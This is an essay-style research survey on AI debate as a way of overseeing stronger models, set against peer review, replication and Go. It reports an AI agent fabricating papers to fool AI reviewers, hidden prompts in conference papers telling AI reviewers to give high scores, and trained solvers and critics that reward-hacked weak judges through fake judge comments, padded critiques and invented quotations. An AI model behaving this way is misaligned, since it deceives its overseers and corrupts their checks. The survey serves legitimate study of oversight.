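Deliberate fraud is harder for reviewers to detect. *Peer Review*, an overview of the process, calls the process "inept at identifying fraudulent manuscripts", citing two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that *Science* published. Lisa Wells, in the other letter about Smith's article, argued that neither peer review nor open discussion online can work without honesty. Debate is supposed to work even when one side is dishonest, so the successes of peer review, which relies on good faith, are limited evidence that debate would work.

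A fraudster can also choose which results to invent, and would naturally choose positive ones, which reviewers examine less closely. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues. The researchers sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper about a medical trial. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the methods were the same. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, found fewer errors and gave the methods a higher score.

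*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of AI reviewers against a liar. An AI agent wrote papers about experiments it had never run, using tricks such as comparing its method with weak ones or hiding a gap in a proof. Three language models then reviewed the papers. They accepted most of the fakes that used the most successful tricks. When asked to look specifically for fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance.

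The reviewers were models from early 2025, and newer ones might do better. But the liar was less optimized to fool reviewers than a trained debater would be. It had no information about them and, unlike a debater in self-play, couldn't learn from their verdicts.

Some human authors have attacked AI reviewers more directly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that papers at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to give them good scores. Such text would probably fool few human reviewers, so AI reviewers are more vulnerable to it. An opponent in a debate could point it out, but that would help only if the judge hadn't already obeyed it.

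Jiang and colleagues also found that the AI reviewers often noticed signs of fabrication and still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether a separate judge, as in debate, would have acted on those signs.

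## The time allowed: how science corrects errors after publication

Even after a fabricated result passes peer review, other scientists can repeat the experiment, reanalyze the data or test a rival theory, and the journal can retract the paper if the result doesn't hold up. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025), call self-correction fundamental to science and treat peer review as only one form of it. On this view, the low detection rates of individual reviewers matter less than whether scientists correct wrong results in the years after publication.

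### Repeating the study

A replication repeats a study with new data. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 researchers spent about three years repeating 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. If all the original effects had been real and correctly measured, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have appeared again. Only 35 did, and the average effect was half as large as in the original studies.

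The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than either team's expertise did. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Of the results with an original p-value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with only 2 of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. A critic with only the original papers could therefore have made a fair guess about which findings were weak.

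SCORE, the newest large project, involved 865 researchers and covers the social and behavioral sciences more widely. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Tyner and 291 co-authors, reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original, while another 10% had a significant result in the opposite direction. Biology has similar problems. In an earlier project on cancer research, fewer than half of the results from 50 experiments held up, according to The New York Times (2026).

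SCORE's researchers also went back to the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives these results:

| What the researchers repeated | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same analysis of the same data | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of analyses led to the original conclusion |
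| The same question with new data | 164 | 49% replicated |

Critics often couldn't get the data, which was available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 77% of the repeated analyses matched the original results precisely, compared with 11% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

These percentages don't measure the share of papers that are false. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method. The Open Science Collaboration warns that a replication can fail because of an unnoticed difference in participants or procedure. Two people can agree on every number in a replication and still disagree about whether it succeeded, which doesn't happen with a Go score.

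Replication is also slow and rare. The psychology results appeared seven years after the original papers, and the SCORE results appeared at least seven years after. SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers and replicated about 4% of them.

### Slow corrections

A rival theory can expose an error when the two theories predict different things. Jason Hu (2026), in *When Errors Become Consensus*, gives the example of Justus von Liebig, a famous chemist who believed that protein powers the muscles. In 1865 he launched a meat extract based on that idea. The same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein and measured the nitrogen they excreted, which shows how much protein a body has used. They had used too little protein to power the climb, so fats and carbohydrates must have supplied most of the energy. Liebig defended his theory aggressively, and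 it influenced research and diets for decades.

Hu, who works on research integrity for an academic publisher, thinks Liebig was wrong rather than dishonest. A reader replied with the opposite case, Gregor Mendel, whose correct work on heredity had little effect on other scientists until 1900.

Retraction is the formal remedy, but the news often doesn't reach people who use the result. Hu cites a trial of omega-3 supplements for chronic lung disease, which was retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 publications were still citing it positively, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Kaurov and Oreskes investigated a widely cited, seemingly independent safety review of the herbicide glyphosate. Documents from lawsuits against the manufacturer, Monsanto, revealed that its employees had ghostwritten the review. People kept citing it afterward, including in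 policy documents and on Wikipedia.

Science can correct itself only if corrections keep pace with new errors, and Hu argues that they no longer do. Businesses called paper mills now produce fake papers in bulk, and language models repeat false claims from retracted papers without mentioning the retractions. In a reply to a reader, Hu adds that self-correction is a weak safeguard if it comes after the decisions it should inform. This applies to AI debate too, because the user wants to act on the answer now.

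### A paper with altered images

In 2006 *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues, which linked memory loss in Alzheimer's disease to one form of the protein amyloid beta. The paper became one of the most cited in the field. News From The States reports that hundreds of millions of dollars then went into similar research.

The exposure began with separate research on Simufilan, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Cassava. Two neuroscientists had found flaws and misconduct in this research and bet that Cassava's shares would fall. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, their lawyer brought in Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, who found duplicated and altered images in several papers about the drug. Schrag then searched the wider literature and noticed Lesné's name on several papers with suspicious images.

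Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reported in July 2022 that Schrag had alerted the university, the journals and the US National Institutes of Health early that year. *Science* magazine had just published the story after its own six-month investigation. Hobbyists had also been looking. *The Rise of the Science Sleuths* describes Kevin Patrick, a financial adviser near Seattle who taught himself to spot manipulated images and practiced by asking other volunteers about his suspicions.

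*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, 18 years after publishing it and almost two years after the allegations became public. In the *Retraction Note* (2024), the editors cite signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and add that the data can't be verified from the surviving records. Ashe and five other authors agreed with the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one author didn't respond. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that researchers kept relying on the paper for years after others disputed it.

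The evidence that settled the matter had been in the published images since 2006. Finding it took skill and a reason to look, but no new experiment. Debate is supposed to give an opponent that reason, so the case suggests that an opponent could have found the problem much sooner.

The motive isn't enough by itself, though, because a short seller profits when investors believe a criticism, whether or not it is true, just as a debater wins when the judge believes one. In this case, other people could compare the accusations with the images. We also know about the case only because somebody exposed it, so we can't use it to estimate how many altered images nobody has found.

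### One debate against years of criticism

Scientists can settle an argument by running a new experiment, but debaters usually have to rely on existing evidence. SCORE gives a rough idea of how well people can judge claims without new data, because it also asked people to predict which claims would replicate. By the best-performing measure, structured group discussion was right 76% of the time and a prediction market 78%. About half the papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Three automated methods were not consistently effective. Nobody in the discussion groups was assigned to mislead the others, so these figures may be too high for a debate that includes a liar.

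A published paper also has many potential critics, and one may be enough to expose an error. If each of 1,000 readers has an independent 0.5% chance of noticing and reporting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Adding copies of Bob to a debate wouldn't have the same effect, because copies tend to miss the same errors.

Scientists who fabricate papers also risk their careers. Suppose each fabricated paper has a 5% chance of exposure. Someone who publishes 30 of them has a 79% chance of being caught at least once, and one exposure leads people to check the rest. A weak check on each paper can therefore strongly deter fraud over a career, if the fraudster considers the long-term risk.

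Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. Debaters could remember earlier debates, but the researchers argue that this wouldn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. A debater caught lying loses that debate and starts the next one with a clean record. Training partly replaces a reputation by making debaters less likely to tell lies that usually lose, but it also makes them more likely to tell lies that usually win.

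Debate gives critics more reason to look for errors than science does. Hu observes that everyone benefits from an accurate scientific record but almost nobody gets rewarded for correcting it. The British Psychological Society reported that when Brian Nosek presented the 2015 psychology results as an example of self-correction, he said the researchers had volunteered for a project that would bring them little individual credit. In debate, a critic as able as the author wins by finding the flaw, and starts looking before anyone has relied on the answer.

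Scientists are getting some of this help from software. Kaurov and Oreskes mention services that scan millions of figures for duplication and manipulation, and a project that uses AI models to check published mathematical proofs.

### Can one counterexample settle it?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that refuting a general claim is logically easier than proving it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. A refutation has the form "if theory T is true, we will observe O; we don't observe O; therefore T is false."

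This may be the best philosophical support for the refutation claim. Someone who makes a false general claim can lose to a single exception. But this advantage depends on the form of the claim, which the liar can choose. If Alice falsely says that a black swan exists somewhere, Bob would have to search the whole world to refute her. No single observation strictly contradicts a claim about probability either, so a liar who says that a drug harms one patient in a thousand can keep defending that claim after a great many patients have taken the drug unharmed.

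Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, had already raised a deeper problem in 1906. Scientists never test a theory alone. Their prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → O

If O doesn't appear, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but logic doesn't show which. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and discovered Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, some astronomers looked for another planet, but there wasn't one, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that we can keep any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs.

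Replicators face this problem in practice. Tyner and colleagues ask how to repeat a 2009 study of American political behavior today if the original used President Obama as an example. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the replication fails, a defender of the original can say that the replicators chose the wrong leader, and Tyner and colleagues consider that a reasonable dispute.

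A dishonest debater could use the same defense indefinitely, blaming a different assumption each time. To prevent this, Popper argued that scientists should say in advance what they would accept as a refutation. A judge could demand the same of debaters, just as Alice had to commit to one faulty line in the long mathematical proof. Her commitment works because a proof has a fixed list of lines. But nobody can write down every assumption behind an experiment, so a liar in a scientific debate will usually have another one to blame.

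### Judging other people's arguments

A refutation also has to convince the judge. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber cite a review in which 40% of people failed, on an abstract test, to draw Popper's inference that if T implies O and O is false, then T is false. They say people draw the same inference easily when they need it to evaluate what someone is telling them.

Their explanation is that human reasoning evolved for arguing. People who want to persuade others look mainly for points in their own favor, so they are poor critics of their own views. People also need to avoid being misled, so they are much better at evaluating what others say.

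The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in experiments where groups discussed it, the figure reached 80%. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after somebody thoroughly convinced them they were wrong.

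In a later experiment, Mercier and others asked people to evaluate arguments about reasoning problems, and secretly included one that the participant had written earlier. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half the participants did notice, and that the researchers excluded them. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the logic problems, so the rest may have been paying little attention.

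This research supports having one party argue and another judge. But a listener can check the whole answer to the card puzzle once someone explains it, and nobody in those groups had been told to defend a wrong answer. Mercier and Sperber limit the finding that "truth wins" to problems with a demonstrably correct answer, and say that group results on other tasks are very mixed. They also report that when everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to strengthen the shared opinion, because nobody examines the arguments for it. Two copies of one AI system that share a mistake could similarly strengthen a judge's belief in it, because neither would challenge it.

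### Brandolini's law

Brandolini's law, a popular saying, seems to contradict the refutation claim directly. It holds that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. According to the blog post *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated it in 2013 after watching Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a television talk show. Nobody derived the factor of ten from data. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls it a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

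Correcting a false claim is hard partly because the correction has to reach the people who heard the claim. This is one reason the omega-3 trial kept receiving positive citations. A debate has one judge, who hears both sides, so this difficulty largely disappears.

The law also doesn't imply that false claims survive careful examination. Nonsense takes little effort to produce when its author doesn't care whether it's true, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used that indifference to distinguish bullshit from lying. A talk show guest may face no consequences for being wrong, but a debater's false claim has to withstand an expert opponent, and claims that can do that should be harder to produce. The law compares the effort of refuting a false claim with the effort of making it, while the refutation claim is about how hard it is to win with one.

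A lie can take more effort to refute than to tell and still lose. If it takes one minute to tell and ten to refute, the honest side can win every time, provided the judge allows ten minutes. The extra effort becomes a problem when both sides get the same amount of time, as they normally would in a debate.

Suppose each side has ten turns, and a false claim takes one turn to make and ten to refute. On a talk show, a guest could use the Gish gallop, making ten false claims that the opponent would need a hundred turns to refute. Under Irving and colleagues' rule that one refuted point is enough to lose, this tactic fails because the honest debater can spend all ten turns on the weakest claim. The liar would do better to make a single false claim that takes eleven turns to refute. A longer limit would give the honest debater time to refute that claim, but it wouldn't solve the problem of an obfuscated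 argument, whose flaw neither debater can find.

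## The experiments: debates in natural language

Researchers have also tested debate directly. They choose questions with known answers, have people or AI systems argue about them, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

That number needs a baseline. One option is the judge answering without help. Another is consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge. Researchers usually assign the adviser a side at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

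Debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than with no help. Suppose a judge alone is right 70% of the time, and an adviser can talk this judge into either answer 80% of the time. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer and 20% when the adviser argues for the wrong one, which averages 50% if the two cases are equally common. If debate gets the judge to 65%, it beats consultancy by 15 points but is 5 points worse than no help.

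### Evidence that nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came first, though it used pixels instead of language. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if not. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2% with the commitment and to 59.7% without it.

The commitment helped because it let the honest debater choose different pixels against each lie. Against a liar committed to 8, the debater could reveal the pixels that looked least like an 8 and ignore the other digits. The gain didn't come from cutting the judge's options from ten to two, because the true digit still had to beat every alternative. The researchers played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies worked.

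Few later experiments have come as close to optimal play. Before each move, both programs simulated 10,000 continuations and could use the judge to find out how each would end.

Reading tests apply the same idea to language. The debaters read a story that the judge can't see and argue over the answer to a question about it. They may quote short passages, which the software marks as genuine, so a debater can choose a misleading quotation but can't pass off an invented one as genuine.

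In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two early studies with human debaters and judges, with one round of argument in the first and two in the second. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either study, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models).

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The stories were science fiction, about 28,000 characters long on average, and each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

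| Who argued | Sessions | Judge was right | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, debating | 154 | 84% | ±6 points |
| One person, as consultant | 96 | 74% | ±9 points |
| Two copies of GPT-4, debating | 87 | 78% | ±9 points |
| GPT-4, as consultant | 76 | 80% | ±9 points |

The margins are 95% ranges calculated from the number of sessions. With human debaters, debate beat consultancy (p = 0.04). The researchers didn't test the judge alone, but in 91% of the debates the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. An unaided judge would have been close to guessing, so debate clearly beat an unaided judge too.

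Judges did no better with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. As a dishonest consultant, it misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than human debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant needs the quotations because nobody has any reason to trust the consultant's word. In a debate, a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent doesn't challenge it. Irving and colleagues noticed this in their cat-or-dog game. If Alice lies about the color of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can take that as an admission that she's right. Go professionals who stop before the final count rely on the same inference.

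Judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Some debates had several of these problems. Better debaters and a minimum number of rounds might fix much of this. Michael and colleagues warn that liars may have winning strategies that their debaters didn't find.

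In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran reading-comprehension debates between language models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. The same year, Arnesen and colleagues used self-play to train models to win such debates, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that this training also improved judges' accuracy. This result matters more than most of the other positive results because the debaters had been trained to defend wrong answers.

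Kenton and colleagues extended the reading tests to two more sets of questions in 2024. Debate again beat consultancy and the judge alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did even better when it could read the article.

These results fit the Go comparison best, because the judge has something definite to check and the opponent makes sure that the relevant part gets checked. But the judges' handicap was not having the text, whereas someone who can't evaluate a move by AlphaZero can already see the whole board.

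### Two debates between experts

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe informal debates in which the judges also lacked expertise. The debaters were people at OpenAI who knew theoretical computer science, and the judges were laypeople.

The first debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The debaters could point the judge to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. They kept conversation with the judge to a minimum so that nobody could spot the liar from facial expressions, and then showed the transcript to more laypeople.

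In this debate, the honest expert never learned that the judge had misunderstood the question, and the liar won even though the judge was in the room.

Genuine quotations don't help a judge who uses them to answer the wrong question. A novice counting a Go board can't make this mistake, because the rules define what the count is for. In the reading study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates that went wrong.

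In the second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to know a fast method. The honest expert was allowed to use one sentence from Wikipedia, and chose one stating that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. They argued that a step in the liar's method broke this rule. The liar was still making excuses when the debate reached its word limit, but all the judges picked the honest expert.

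The judge's questions probably helped. The topic had changed too, however, and Irving and Askell say that the transcripts aren't meant as data.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient substitute for a real difference in ability between the judge and the debaters. It is harder to test debates in which the judge has the same material as the debaters but is worse at reasoning about it.

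Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, using 128 questions from each of several sets. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds in front of one of four judges. Debate beat consultancy, but the comparison with the judge alone was much less favorable:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
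| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

There was no clear difference on questions with images either (p = 0.11). Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with the Go comparison, because a novice would learn very little from a game of Go stopped after a third of its moves.

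The researchers also gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The ratings by Engels and colleagues couldn't separate the two. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer. This advantage may have grown slightly on reading questions as debaters got stronger, but the other text questions showed no clear trend.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the truth has an advantage, but it isn't quite evidence for the refutation claim. The debaters gave only opening arguments, so they had no chance to refute each other. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them less convincing when they lied.

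*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a tougher version of consultancy as its baseline, in which the adviser always argued for an answer it had proposed itself. In the debates, a second copy of the same model was the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score even if most of the answers are right.

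| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (p < 0.01) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 (p < 0.01) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

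The first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges who read the critic's argument scored within three points of the critic. Debate therefore probably beat the judge alone in those pairings as well.

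Most of the benefit came from catching errors. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of this drop came from the critic's first statement, and adding rebuttals changed very few verdicts.

That setup looks much more like peer review than Go, since in peer review an expert writes one report and somebody else reads it and decides. The failures look similar too, because the judge can act like an editor who forwards the reviewers' comments without reading the paper. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the critic had said.

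The critic could agree with the answer, so nobody in this experiment had to lie. Like the planted-error studies, the experiment measures how well a critic finds honest mistakes.

### The same debates, different judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each. Judges chose which statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward, so each judge's first answer served as the baseline for judging without debate.

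Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group, accuracy changed little after a consultant's advice, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The judges started out doing worse than chance, so they would have improved to 50% if reading the debate had merely made them abandon their first opinions and guess at random. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. That sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. Final accuracy was nine points higher than in the consultancy group, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. So there is good evidence that debate changed people's minds for the better, but much weaker evidence that it left them better informed than consultancy did.

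When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028). Under Condorcet's theorem, voting should work this way when individual judges are slightly better than chance.

The AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
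| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models had probably already learned the facts, so debate couldn't help much. That doesn't explain the result for Gemma, a small model whose accuracy fell from nearly three-quarters on its own to no better than chance after a debate between two experts.

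In these experiments, the same debates helped one judge and badly misled another, so a developer would have to test each judge separately. Neither Go nor peer review would lead us to expect this. In Go, a novice and a professional who count the same finished board get the same score. The result fits Irving and Askell's suspicion that there is a threshold of judging ability, although more capable judges didn't consistently gain more.

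The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read, after instructing each judge to start with a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers suggest that the Sonnet 4 result could challenge the refutation claim. The challenge seems weak, because the judges were trying to agree and had no reward for exposing an error.

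### Separate arguments and agreement

The next study's results are worse for debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

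| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between the experts | 49.2% |
| Each expert's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| The experts trying to reach agreement | 62.1% |

The judge was almost 30 percentage points more accurate with debate than alone, but picking at random between the experts' two answers would have been right 50% of the time. On average, then, the debates narrowed the judge's options to two answers but gave no useful help in choosing between them. Accuracy in debate varied widely, from 33% to 69%, depending on the questions, the experts and the judge.

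In the cooperative method, each expert reads the other's argument, identifies the point on which their disagreement depends, and may switch sides. This method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, experts and judge, and the gap was statistically significant in eight of them.

The judge contributed almost nothing to this success. The experts agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues report, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The accuracy is therefore that of two experts consulting each other. Someone who knew which expert in each pair was better, and always trusted that one, would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%. The researchers assume the experts are broadly honest, and say both methods would be similarly vulnerable if they weren't.

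Separate arguments did better than debate on average. They resemble peer review, with its independent reports, more than Go, where moves mean nothing without the replies. These judges may have lost track of a five-round exchange, as the researchers suggest happened on some of the hardest questions.

### Training debaters to win

Most AI debaters so far have followed written instructions to argue a side. The refutation claim matters most for systems trained to win debates, and results for those systems are recent.

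In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The solver, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the solver model also trained as a critic, and its reward as critic was higher the less often the judge accepted a solution. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy but kept them out of this training.

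Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions had such comments. The judge's marks kept rising while the answers got worse.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers stayed reliable for much longer. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers for training. The gain of two points is small but unlikely to be luck, since the researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

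This is a comparison with the judge alone, and it measures how often the solver was right rather than how often the judge was, so it is closer to what the 2018 proposal promised than the earlier studies were. The researchers also matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training and saw no clear sign of the cycling that can disrupt self-play.

The critic's behavior is less encouraging. It was rewarded for getting solutions rejected even when they were correct. Some versions were told to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely conceded anything. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques got longer until the critic won on almost every problem, including those with correct solutions, because the judge favored longer text.

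The main results come from runs in which the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Neither Go nor peer review has an equivalent problem, since Go moves have no length to exploit and a reviewer gains nothing from getting a good paper rejected.

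Finally, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have checked these claims against the problem and solution it was given, but it often believed the critic anyway. Similarly, NeurIPS reviewers let invented references through.

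Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to the level it had reached with the normal judge. Although the replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, the judge started considering the mathematics again. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference.

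## The rules: supplying what debate lacks

In the mathematics experiment, a 150-word limit kept the critic from winning by length alone. Go's rules already include such limits, and since 2019 researchers have been trying to write rules that set them for arguments in words.

Researchers added the rules because free discussion worked badly. At OpenAI that year, people debated puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges were meant to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Liars ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or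 steered the discussion away from their weak points.

### Pinning down a liar

The simplest remedy is to make debaters commit to their claims, which had already helped the honest side in the digit experiment. Under the OpenAI rules, both debaters state a few short claims at the same time, then each objects to the other's claims. A debater can accept an objection or stake the debate on rejecting it. The next round is only about that objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the liar choose which dispute to pursue.

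Commitment gives a claim some of the permanence of a stone on a Go board, but only if the words have one meaning. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack.

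Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim, so the copy doesn't know which half is now in dispute. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the honest side attacks whichever half is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. Both sides then know what the claim is, as Go players know where the stones are. AI debaters are easy to copy, but the researchers had to approximate copying when the debaters were people. The rule also assumes that a liar can't avoid both outcomes by staying vague, and Barnes and colleagues thought some evasive strategy might still succeed.

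A debater loses if one flaw in their case is exposed, which gives judges a clear test for who wins. Judges were told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so they could look for proof of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases. They could also accept anything both debaters agreed on. This works only if the honest debater makes no slips and the flaw lies in a single claim. A liar can make several true claims that mislead when put together, so a later version let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion.

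When a claim is uncertain, picking the better answer can reward overconfidence. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the liar wins 98% of the time.

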